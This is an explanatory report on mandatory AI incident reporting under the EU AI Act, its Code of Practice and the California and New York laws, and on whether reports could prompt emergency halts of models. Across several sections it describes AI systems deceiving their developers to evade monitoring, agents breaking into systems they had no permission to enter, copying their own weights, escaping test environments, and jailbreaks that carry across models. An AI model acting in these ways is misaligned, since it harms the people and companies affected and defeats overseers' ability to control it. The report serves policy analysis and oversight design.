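# Mandatory AI Incident Reports and Emergency Pause Decisions

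## What would it mean to halt an AI system because of an incident report?

AI incident reporting means telling a responsible body, usually a public authority, that an AI system has caused harm or nearly caused it. The practice comes from older safety-critical industries, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews nine of them for lessons. In the United States, airlines, hospitals and makers of medical devices must report certain accidents, and since 1975 aviation workers have been able to report lesser mishaps to a voluntary scheme that NASA runs for the aviation regulator. AI had nothing comparable until recently, though researchers and campaigners kept public databases of AI failures drawn from press coverage and volunteers' submissions. The European Union, California and New York have since passed laws requiring AI developers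 to report certain events to an authority, within deadlines ranging from 24 hours to 15 days.

Deadlines that short suggest that the reports could be used for more than record-keeping. If a company tells an authority that its model has begun to do something dangerous, someone could halt the model because of that report. Whether this could work depends on how quickly the report arrives and how credible it is.

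An *incident report* is a notice about a harmful or dangerous AI event that a person files with a public authority because a law or code requires it. A newspaper story, a customer's complaint or an entry in a public database may contain the same information, but they are voluntary. Wei and Heim found no consensus in mid-2025 on what counts as an incident, and used a broad definition that covers any event that led to real-world harm or could have done so. An event that could have caused harm but did not is a *near miss*. Most legal definitions are narrower. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident", for example, excludes near misses.

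The *reporting window* is the longest time a rule allows for filing a report after the clock starts. The starting point matters as much as the length, because one rule may count from when a company becomes aware of an event and another from when it has reason to believe the event qualifies.

A *halt*, or pause, is a temporary stop to an AI model's training, testing or service. The developer can do this voluntarily, or an authority can order it. A halt is broader than the usual response to a fault, in which engineers tighten a filter or cut off one abusive user and leave the model running.

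### What can be stopped, and by whom

A training run, the long computation in which a developer builds a model, is often the least disruptive thing to stop. Engineers can save its state and resume later, though machines sit idle and the developer loses weeks. A developer can also stop an internal test, in which staff use a model in the company's own systems before any customer depends on it. Stopping a public service is far more disruptive, because people and businesses lose a tool they use every day. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it cannot fully stop the model's use, because copies run on machines it does not control.

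An authority might go further and stop a whole class of models, such as every model that shares a flaw. That case is worth taking seriously because researchers have shown that a jailbreak, a method of getting past a model's safeguards, can carry over from one language model to many others (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, 2025).

In June 2026, a US government order halted a public AI service. On June 12, Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company could comply only by disabling both models for every customer, which it announced the same day. The letter gave no specifics, but Anthropic believed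 the order stemmed from a report of one narrow jailbreak. According to Aydoğan Ağlarcı's *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (2026), the jailbreak consisted of asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration and judged the exposed flaws to be minor, already known and within reach of other public models, and it objected to the order while complying with it. Access was back by July 1. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, reported that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls without ever explaining them, and that they had followed a Pentagon decision to flag Anthropic as a supply chain risk.

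Nothing in these accounts suggests that a mandatory incident report led to the order. The case still shows how quickly the last steps can happen, since the announcement that the models were going offline came at most a few hours after the order arrived. It also shows an authority acting on a finding that the developer disputes. Anthropic objected to the evidence but accepted the principle. Shortly before, as the technology site Lowyat noted in *US Govt Orders Anthropic To Suspend Foreign Access*, the company had argued for a global framework under which governments could temporarily pause highly capable AI systems.

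If a developer stops its model before filing an incident report, the report only informs the authority of the halt. A report can cause a halt if the developer has kept the model running and the authority orders it to stop, or if the incident gives reason to stop similar models at other companies. The duty to report may also lead to a halt before any official reads the report, because it brings the incident to the attention of the company's lawyers and managers, who can order a stop themselves.

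### The steps from event to halt

There are seven steps between a dangerous event and an authority ordering a halt because of a report. The table shows them in an invented case. An AI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks on its own) starts copying files from a system it has no permission to enter. The law in this example gives the company 24 hours to report the incident after noticing it.

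| Step | Time | Hours since the step before |
|---|---|---|
| The event starts | Monday, 9:00 | – |
| An engineer notices it in the logs | Thursday, 9:00 | 72 |
| The company judges it reportable | Thursday, 17:00 | 8 |
| The company files the report | Thursday, 21:00 | 4 |
| An official reads the report | Friday, 9:00 | 12 |
| Someone with the power to halt decides to do so | Friday, 15:00 | 6 |
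| The company carries out the stop | Friday, 17:00 | 2 |

The total delay $T$ is the sum of the six waits:

$$T = 72 + 8 + 4 + 12 + 6 + 2 = 104 \text{ hours}$$

The reporting window limits two of those waits, the 8 hours the company spent judging whether the event was reportable and the 4 hours it spent filing. If the law started the clock only once the company had concluded that the event was reportable, the window would limit only the 4 hours of filing. The company used 12 of its 24 hours, so cutting the window to 12 hours would not have made the halt happen any sooner.

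The delay before anyone notices an incident is the hardest to bound. Sidhu and colleagues describe how providers detect problems in layers: fast classifiers screen a model's inputs and outputs, slower ones re-examine whatever the first set flagged, and periodic log reviews look for patterns that both missed. But a study they cite of production incidents in generative AI cloud services found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of them. Those incidents were faults in running services, and the share could be quite different for dangerous model behavior, perhaps higher if the model hides what it does. The signs of trouble may also be split among a cloud provider, a partner firm and the maker of an app built on the model, with none of them seeing enough to be alarmed.

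Judging an incident also takes time because automated monitors produce many alerts, people have to sort the false ones from the real ones, and the industry has no common severity scale. Companies prepare for this. OpenAI, for example, lists escalation thresholds, designated response leads and on-call staff across several teams in an account of its procedures compiled by the Future of Life Institute (2025). These arrangements speed up decisions inside the company, but determining whether the event meets a legal definition can still delay the report.

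The reporting window has no further effect once a report is filed. California's SB 53 requires the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES) to set up a channel through which both developers and members of the public can report incidents, so someone has to pick out the urgent reports. How to sort incoming incident information was still undecided in November 2026, when the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), its study of how to implement the law.

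Outsiders may not even be able to work out afterwards how long the waits were. The European Commission's draft template has fields for the dates an incident started, ended and was detected, but Sidhu and colleagues observe that it formally defines none of them. An "end date" could be the day engineers fixed the system or the day the harm stopped.

### Speed and reliability

A report can justify a halt only if it comes while a halt can still prevent harm. This means $T$ must be smaller than $H$, the time from the start of the event until the harm is complete. In the invented case, the agent finished copying on Wednesday night and had done its damage before anyone noticed, so the Friday halt could only keep it from moving on to another system. Slower harms leave more time to act. A model that gives dangerous advice to a few users each week does most of its damage over months, so a halt after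 104 hours would prevent nearly all of it.

The legal definition of an incident also affects this test. If a duty to report begins only after harm has occurred, the report cannot help prevent that first harm, however short the deadline, though it can help with what follows. Sidhu and colleagues point out that SB 53 departs from this pattern in one respect. It requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, even if nobody has been harmed, when the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

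Automatic cut-offs avoid most of the delay. A switch that trips when traffic passes a set volume doesn't need anyone to notice a problem, judge it, or write or read a report, but it can react only to what its designers chose to measure. People can report things no designer foresaw, which is the main reason to want human reports even though they are slower.

Reporting can also be unreliable in two ways. The authority may receive no report of a real incident (a *missed report*), or it may receive a report that suggests an emergency where there is none (a *false alarm*). Bommasani and colleagues warn of both. They cite evidence of low compliance even with mandatory reporting in other fields, such as that of adverse reactions to vaccines, and they note that reporting schemes with overly broad criteria have sometimes buried useful reports among irrelevant ones. They recommend starting with a tightly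 defined set of harms and widening it after review. That approach is sensible for a system meant to build up consistent data, but it is less suited to one meant to catch emergencies, because an unprecedented event is the most likely to fall outside a narrow list.

Speed and reliability also conflict, since a company that files within hours knows little about what happened. European regulators handle this by asking for reports in stages. The Commission's template begins with what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves the definitive root cause to a final report. Wei and Heim think such a phased duty may suit severe AI incidents, because a first notice lets officials determine whether they need to respond while the company continues investigating. They come no closer than this to treating a report as a trigger, and they expressly exclude emergencies and crises from their study. An official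 who had to decide on a halt would have only the first notice to go on.

### What the reporting laws were written for

Lawmakers chiefly had other purposes in mind. California's law grew out of a working group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened after he vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. In June 2025 the group published its findings as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani and colleagues), which presents incident reporting as a way for government to learn. Regulators find out about harms they did not think to look for, and companies that see a pattern of failures can correct the fault before it causes a costly accident. Regulators and companies can also coordinate their response, and the report stresses getting information to the right people quickly. It adds that such a system costs little to run, partly because the agency waits for reports instead of monitoring continuously.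 Waiting for reports would also make the system a poor way to detect emergencies.

The Carnegie study also puts evidence first. It describes a dilemma in which governments that act early may entrench bad rules and governments that wait may leave society exposed, and it presents SB 53 as an attempt to ease that dilemma by producing evidence for later policy. The law's reporting rules fit that view. From 2027, OES will publish annual reports that anonymize and aggregate the incidents it receives, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). The law names the governor and the legislature as their readers, as the forum post *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains. These reports can inform new legislation, but an anonymized yearly summary cannot stop a model that is misbehaving now.

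Accountability is the other established purpose. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari that found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general cut consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because they deterred careless practice. They also explain that few systems pursue both learning and accountability because people who expect a fine have a reason to keep quiet. NASA's aviation scheme removes names, and with some exceptions the regulator cannot use its reports for enforcement. Halting AI systems because of reports would give companies a stronger reason to keep quiet. The maximum civil penalty under SB 53 is $1 million, but a large developer would probably lose far more if it had to halt its main product for almost three weeks, the length of time Anthropic's two models were restricted.

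Critics of SB 53 have noticed the gap between reporting and acting. Ganz and Koch object in an opinion piece, *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, that a developer need not act on a risk that is likely to turn into harm until the harm has happened. ARI, an advocacy group, makes the related complaint in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no emergency response mechanism. The law does set a 24-hour limit for reporting imminent public threats, as Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* notes. Gathering evidence for policy hardly requires such speed, so the limit was presumably set with the expectation that the recipient would act on the report. ARI proposes a federal law that would let government experts plan for such emergencies and give them the legal authority to respond.

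## What must be reported in the European Union, and by when?

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, contains two separate duties to report serious incidents. One is for companies that supply *high-risk AI systems*, a legal category that covers AI for sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring, policing and running critical infrastructure, and AI that serves as a safety part in products such as medical devices. The other is for developers of *general-purpose models with systemic risk*, the most capable of the models that can do many kinds of task, and it already binds the large AI developers. The duty for high-risk systems is already law but probably won't take effect until December 2027. It still matters because both duties use the same definition of a serious incident.

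### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of several harms. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2025), in *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, sets them out under four heads:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health
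- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The word "irreversible" narrows the infrastructure item considerably. A power cut that engineers repair within a day may not qualify, even if it affects a million people.

The word "indirectly" broadens the reporting duty. In draft guidance from September 2025, the European Commission said that an indirect causal link is enough. If an AI system misreads a medical test and the patient is harmed only because a doctor acts on the result, the provider would have to report it. According to Latham & Watkins, the Commission applied the same reasoning to a loan refused because of a flawed AI assessment and to a hiring tool that puts qualified applicants at a disadvantage. Harms like these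 are slow to surface because a rejected applicant rarely sees how the software assessed the application, and the employer sees only an ordinary rejection. The provider may not learn of a pattern until someone audits the results months later.

### The limits for high-risk systems

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the *provider* to report incidents. The provider is the company that develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. It reports to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product safety rules, in the member state where the incident occurred. If one fault hurts people in six member states, the provider must notify six authorities, each of which must immediately notify the Commission.

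Reports are normally due within 15 days, or within 10 days if a person has died. The limit is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a *widespread infringement*, which is roughly a breach of EU law protecting individuals that harms people across several member states.

These limits are not allowances. In the ordinary 15-day case, a provider must report immediately after it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. The 15 days are a backstop for cases in which the cause stays unclear. If $t_a$ is the day the provider becomes aware of the incident, $t_c$ the day it establishes the link or its likelihood, and $D$ the outer limit in days, the latest lawful filing date is

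$$t_{\text{report}} = \min(t_c,\; t_a + D)$$

where "immediately" means the same day. Suppose a provider learns on 1 March 2028 that its hiring system may have broken discrimination law and confirms the link on 4 March. It has to file on 4 March. The outer limit of 16 March would matter only if the investigation were still open by then.

In practice the outer limit will be much easier to enforce. An authority can often establish from emails or customer complaints when a company heard about an incident, but the company's own engineers judge when they became reasonably sure of the cause. When someone has died, the Act lowers the bar and requires the provider to report as soon as it *suspects* a causal relationship. In the two-day cases, the Act requires an immediate report without mentioning a causal link.

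It is not entirely clear when the 15-day outer limit starts. It makes more sense to count from when the provider learns of the harm and has some reason to think that its system was involved. A provider could argue that the 15 days start only when it knows that its system led to the harm, because a serious incident is by definition one that an AI system led to. But the 15 days would then begin on the same day as the duty to report immediately, which would make the outer limit almost pointless.

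It is also unclear whose awareness starts the time limit. The limit runs from the day when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" (an organization that uses the system in its work) becomes aware. This could mean that the provider's time starts when the deployer learns of the incident, or the deployer's awareness could matter only when the deployer has to file the report itself. On the first reading, the provider's two days could run out before anyone told it what had happened.

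Article 73 lets a provider file an incomplete first report and complete it later, so a lack of information does not justify waiting. After reporting, the provider must investigate the incident, assess the risk and take corrective action. Another reason to report early is that the provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, such as by rewriting a faulty component. Switching the system off leaves the evidence intact, so it is probably the legally safer immediate step.

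Many of the most serious incidents will never be reported under Article 73. If a provider of a system on the Act's list of sensitive uses already has an equivalent duty to report under another EU law, Article 73 requires it to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The same applies to AI in medical devices. The Commission's draft guidance cites critical infrastructure as a sector with equivalent duties, under the EU's cybersecurity law. Providers would then report many of the incidents covered by the two-day limit to other officials under other rules, and someone who reads only the AI reports could miss a failing power grid.

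### The limits for general-purpose models

The other duty is in Article 55(1)(c), quoted in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* by the law firm alliance act legal. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, and to national authorities where appropriate. The law presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The experts who drafted the accompanying rules assumed that these duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

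Article 55 contains no number of days. The numbers come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that the Commission published in 2025 to help developers comply with the Act. Its rules on incidents make up Commitment 9 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Under Measure 9.3, a company that has signed the Code sends an initial report within a limit that depends on what its model led to, directly or indirectly:

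- **two days** for a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure
- **five days** for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the *exfiltration* of model weights, which means that the model itself or an unauthorized person accesses them in secure storage or transfers them out of it
- **10 days** for a person's death
- **15 days** for serious harm to a person's mental or physical health, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment

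A company must report an event even without proof, if it suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model caused it. The time limits apply "save in exceptional circumstances", which the Code does not define.

The clock starts when the company becomes aware of *the involvement of its model*. This is later and clearer than the starting point in Article 73, because a company can know about an incident for days without knowing that its model was involved. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, from July 11 to 13, 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, but OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until July 20, nine days after the attack began, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). If the five-day limit applied, OpenAI had until July 25 to report. Five days counted from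 the start of the attack would have run out on July 16, four days before OpenAI knew that it had anything to report.

Measure 9.1 could shorten this interval a little. It commits companies to looking for incidents beyond their own logs, in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They must also tell users and the businesses that build on their models how to report incidents to the company or to the authorities. A company that searched outside sources thoroughly might have started checking its own agents on July 16, when the attack became public. But the Code sets no limit on how long a company may take to discover an incident.

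### Break-ins and near misses

The five-day limit is the most important for halting a misbehaving model, because a model that breaks into other systems or copies its own weights may still be doing so when the report arrives. It also has the weakest legal basis. Article 3(49) doesn't include cybersecurity breaches among its listed harms, and under the Code's glossary, the Act's definitions prevail over any competing reading of the Code. A company could therefore argue that a break-in is a serious incident only if it also damages property, breaches fundamental rights or causes another listed harm. On this argument, a developer that caught its model copying its own weights to an outside server would have nothing to report until one of those harms occurred.

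The argument probably shouldn't persuade a company that has signed the Code. Measure 9.3 lists breaches alongside deaths and other harms as enough on their own to trigger a report, and the Code's recitals call for an interpretation focused on reducing systemic risk. A company that has not signed has a stronger case for the argument, since only the Act binds that company.

Similar doubt applies to models that a company hasn't released. The Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model *and* places it on the market. The Code covers the "entire model lifecycle", including development before release, but a company could still question whether the Act obliges it to report what an unreleased model did during an internal test. A gap here would be serious, because a test is much easier to halt than a public service.

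Commentators have questioned which incidents must be reported under the Act. The legal scholar Maarten Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the Hugging Face incident reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, an article for a company that sells AI training, suggests that OpenAI has filed at least one report that the Act may not have required.

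Near misses are a minor part of the Code. Measure 9.2 lists nine kinds of information that a company must track and report, and data on near misses appears only in the ninth, as an example of patterns that may be connected to a serious incident. A near miss therefore never triggers a report. If engineers block a model's first three attempts to get out of a test environment and the fourth succeeds, the AI Office would hear about the first three only after the fourth. Even then, the initial report might leave them out, because it has to contain only the first seven kinds of information.

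### What the reports contain

Those seven items are the dates of the incident, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the material that shows the model's involvement, the company's response, and any recommendations the company makes to the authorities. The recommendations are optional, and they are the only part of the report where the company could directly propose a halt, for example because other companies' models share the same flaw. The eighth item, a root cause analysis, can wait, and so can anything the company doesn't yet know, as long as it records the gap in the report.

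As act legal points out, the Commission's template for these reports has no clear field to show whether a filing is initial, intermediate or final. An official would want to know at once whether a report is the first notice of an incident still under way.

Until an incident is resolved, the company must send an updated report at least every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days of resolution. An incident counts as resolved once the company has taken measures to remedy the harm, where possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. Because the company takes those measures itself, it largely determines when the 60 days begin.

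The Code allows a company to include several similar incidents in the report or reports on the first one, if they all occur within the reporting timelines. If a company files an initial report on a break-in by its model on the second day and discovers another on the fourth, it could perhaps leave the new one for its next update, almost four weeks later. The AI Office would then have to decide on a halt without knowing about the second break-in.

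Measure 9.4 requires companies to keep their incident records for at least five years. According to the Code's recitals, documenting events as they happen is useful because the information leading up to an incident is often scattered and may have been lost or overwritten by the time a company becomes aware of the incident. Scattered or missing information would also make it harder to check a first report quickly.

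### Who has signed, and what binds the rest

The Commission's list of signatories in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which includes the reporting rules. Meta publicly refused to sign.

A company that hasn't signed the Code still has to comply with Article 55, but it has to show the Commission by some other adequate means that it does. Its only reporting deadline is "without undue delay". The AI Office would probably judge delays against the Code's limits, but it would have to argue in each case that, say, an 18-day wait was undue. Signing makes things more predictable, but a signatory that keeps to every limit could in principle still be in breach of the law. According to act legal, the Commission and the EU's AI Board accept the Code as an adequate way to show compliance, but the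 recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, state that such codes do not create a presumption of conformity.

### What applies now

The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. It left the duties for general-purpose models, including incident reporting, on their original timetable, as the National Law Review noted. The AI Office has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. On 29 August it sent developers its first binding requests for information, some about safety, security and how companies monitor their models after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Act allows the Commission to use such requests to check compliance with Article 55, so it can ask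 developers how they track incidents without waiting for one to occur.

Read by itself, Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026. The amending regulation delays Sections 1 to 3 of the AI Act's Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for systems on the list of sensitive uses, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 73 is in a different chapter, and the regulation doesn't amend it. The law firm White & Case confirms in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) that the delay is limited to Chapter III.

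The duty to report in Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk. Until Article 6 applies, the duty probably binds nobody. The transitional rule in Article 111(2) supports this reading. With few exceptions, it exempts operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates from the Act, unless they significantly change the system's design afterwards. The Commission doesn't appear to have said publicly how it reads these provisions together, and a cautious provider might report anyway. Some countries may not yet have an authority ready to receive the report, since the regulation that postponed these rules gives the late establishment of national authorities as a reason for the delay.

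The exemption for systems already on sale will continue after the delay ends. According to the regulation's recitals, a provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the relevant date can go on selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. A provider that first sold a credit-scoring system in November 2027 could still be selling it unchanged in 2035 with no duty to report under Article 73. The main exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030. Software companies tend to change their products often, which will bring many systems under the law sooner, but only if the changes are significant. For machinery, the Commission must write equivalent reporting requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by August 2028.

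The regulation also adds Article 75(1a), which requires providers to report to the AI Office instead of a national authority if their high-risk system is under the AI Office's exclusive supervision. This mainly concerns systems that a company has built on its own general-purpose model and systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists this among the changes that companies should prioritize. For a company such as OpenAI or Google, the AI Office could receive reports about both a model and the products built on it, which should help officials notice when incidents have a common cause.

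The arrangement has gaps. AI for critical infrastructure generally stays with the national authorities, even if its maker also built the underlying model, so the fastest reports will often bypass the AI Office. The AI Office must promptly pass the information on to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If a company with its representative in Ireland has an incident in Portugal, the new article requires the AI Office to inform the Irish authority but does not mention the Portuguese one.

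The Commission was supposed to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. It published only a draft, on 26 September 2025, and took comments until 7 November, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The final version was due by August 2026 but doesn't seem to have appeared. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, a review of developments up to July 2026, covers new guidance on risk classification, general-purpose AI and transparency but none on reporting incidents. Until the guidance is final, providers have no final official answer on when a provider counts as aware of an incident or how strong an indirect link must be. The postponement makes the guidance less urgent, but companies will need time to build the monitoring that a two-day limit requires.

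The table lists the EU limits. Those under Article 73 will probably have practical effect only from December 2027 or August 2028, while the others already apply.

| Rule | Trigger | Start of the clock | Limit | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 73 | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or widespread infringement | Provider or, where applicable, deployer becomes aware of the incident | Immediately, at most 2 days | National authority where the incident occurred, or the AI Office for systems it supervises |
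| Article 73 | Death | Same | Immediately on suspicion of a causal link, at most 10 days | Same |
| Article 73 | Other serious incidents | Same | Immediately once a causal link is established or reasonably likely, at most 15 days | Same |
| Article 55, without the Code | Any serious incident | Not specified | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Company becomes aware of its model's involvement | 2 days | AI Office and, as applicable, national authorities |
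| Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of model weights | Same | 5 days | Same |
| Code of Practice | Death | Same | 10 days | Same |
| Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental rights obligations | Same | 15 days | Same |
| Code of Practice, updates | Incident still unresolved | Initial report | At least every 4 weeks | Same |
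| Code of Practice, final report | Incident resolved | Resolution | 60 days | Same |

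## What must be reported in California and New York, and by when?

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education) define a reportable event in nearly identical words, and both require emergencies to be reported within 24 hours. They differ mainly in the ordinary deadline, which is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as a similar law in Illinois. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and the final one on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final version borrowed much of California's wording but not its 15-day deadline.

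### Who has to report, and about which models

All three laws bind frontier developers, which roughly means anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. The threshold is ten times the EU's, and the count includes both the original run and later fine-tuning. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, such as publishing a safety framework, but the duty to report incidents doesn't depend on revenue. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the text of the law, applies the 72-hour rule to every frontier developer, although The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, a news summary, presents it as a duty of companies above the revenue line.

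A company can't avoid these laws by having its headquarters elsewhere. The RAISE Act covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates wholly or partly in New York, and SB 53 has no express geographic limit, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the California, New York and Illinois laws effectively reach every major frontier developer worldwide.

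The California and New York rules also cover unreleased models more clearly than the EU rules do. Their definitions include risks from developing, storing and using a model, and the reporting form has a question about whether the incident involved internal use. A company would therefore struggle to argue that the rules don't cover an event inside its own systems.

The reporting duty may not cover a model that is still in its first training run. The duty concerns incidents involving a "frontier model", which the laws define as a model that "was trained" with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and a model halfway through training may not have reached that number. Its developer already counts as a frontier developer in both states because it intends to pass the threshold, but it could argue that it has no frontier model to report on yet.

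### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The definition of a reportable incident depends on the term "catastrophic risk". Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), this is a foreseeable and material risk that the way a company develops, stores, uses or deploys its frontier model will contribute materially to one of two outcomes:

- death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people
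- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property

The harm has to come from a single incident, and in that incident the model has to do at least one of these things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is either a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
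- evade the control of its developer or user

New York's definition, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), is the same in substance. Deaths and serious injuries count together, so an incident that kills 10 people and seriously injures 41 passes the threshold. The synopsis of the California Assembly privacy committee's analysis, *SB 53*, shortens the test to "more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage", which leaves out injuries and makes the threshold sound harder to meet than it is.

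In other respects the definition is narrow. It excludes ordinary malfunctions, however deadly, unless the model was evading someone's control or doing one of the other listed things. If a model misread scans at a hospital chain and 60 patients died, the deaths would probably not count, because they would come from many separate errors and because misreading a scan is not on the list. The EU's definition of a serious incident would cover each of those deaths.

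The laws also exclude certain risks. A developer doesn't have to count information that people could get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model, lawful activity of the federal government, or harm done in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute. According to the Assembly committee, a fall in a company's share price doesn't count as a loss of property under California's law.

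### The four kinds of critical safety incident

A company must report a *critical safety incident*, which in all three states means any of the following:

- weight theft or tampering: someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them out, and this results in death or bodily injury
- catastrophic harm: a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- loss of control: the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury
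- deception: a frontier model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, under conditions described below

Only the deception item can apply before anyone is harmed. Weight theft and loss of control must be reported only if they cause at least one death or bodily injury. If criminals or a foreign government stole the weights of a leading model, the developer would not have to report the theft under these state laws until someone was hurt. The EU's Code of Practice would require a report within five days.

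The catastrophic harm item is less clear. On the more natural reading, a catastrophic risk has materialized only when more than 50 people have died or been seriously injured, or when damage has exceeded $1 billion. The item could also be read to cover a smaller harm of the same type, such as a model-assisted bioweapon attack that killed three people. A developer that wanted to avoid reporting would choose the first reading, which has good support in the text. "Loss of control" is undefined, so it is debatable whether an agent that exceeded its instructions for an hour before engineers stopped it was ever out of control.

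Lawmakers chose the harm requirement deliberately. The Assembly committee lists it among the changes that narrowed SB 53 to meet opponents' concerns, and says it reduced certain categories "to those that actually result in harm". The law's whistleblower provisions, as FindLaw reproduces them, use a broader definition. They include weight theft that leads only to property damage, and they apply to any foundation model (a general model trained on broad data), whatever its size. This definition helps determine which employees are protected when they raise concerns, but it doesn't expand what the company must report.

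### What the deception item demands

The deception item comes closest to describing an early warning, so its conditions matter most for halting a model in time. They are cumulative:

1. The model uses deceptive techniques against *its developer*. Deceiving a customer or breaking into another company's network is not enough.
2. It does so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. A model that lies about having finished a coding task probably doesn't qualify, because the lie hides poor work and leaves the controls intact.
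3. This happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior.
4. The way it happens demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The exception for evaluations covers only tests meant to provoke deception, such as those in which researchers plant a reason for the model to lie. If a model deceives its developer in a test of something else, such as its hacking skills, the exception shouldn't apply.

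The last condition leaves the most to the developer's judgment. The laws don't specify what level of risk to compare with, how much of an increase is material, or what evidence demonstrates it. Since a catastrophic risk means more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, the developer has to decide whether odd behavior in its own systems has made an outcome of that size more likely. One company could reasonably conclude that any model able to hide its activity from monitors meets the test. Another could just as reasonably conclude that the risk never rose, because the model had no access to anything dangerous and engineers caught it in time. Because the Hugging Face break-in caused no reported deaths or injuries, much of the doubt about whether the state laws would cover such an event comes from this condition.

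Near misses therefore do not trigger a report unless they involve deceiving the developer. For example, if a model openly tries to copy its weights and a firewall blocks the transfer, none of the three states requires a report. The attempt might appear in the summaries of internal risk assessments that developers above the revenue line must send to the state, but these are normally due every three months, which is far too slow for an emergency.

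### California's 15 days

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) within 15 days of "discovering" it. If a model deceives its developer in March and the developer finds out in June, the 15 days begin in June. The Assembly committee's synopsis misstates the deadline as 15 days "of the incident".

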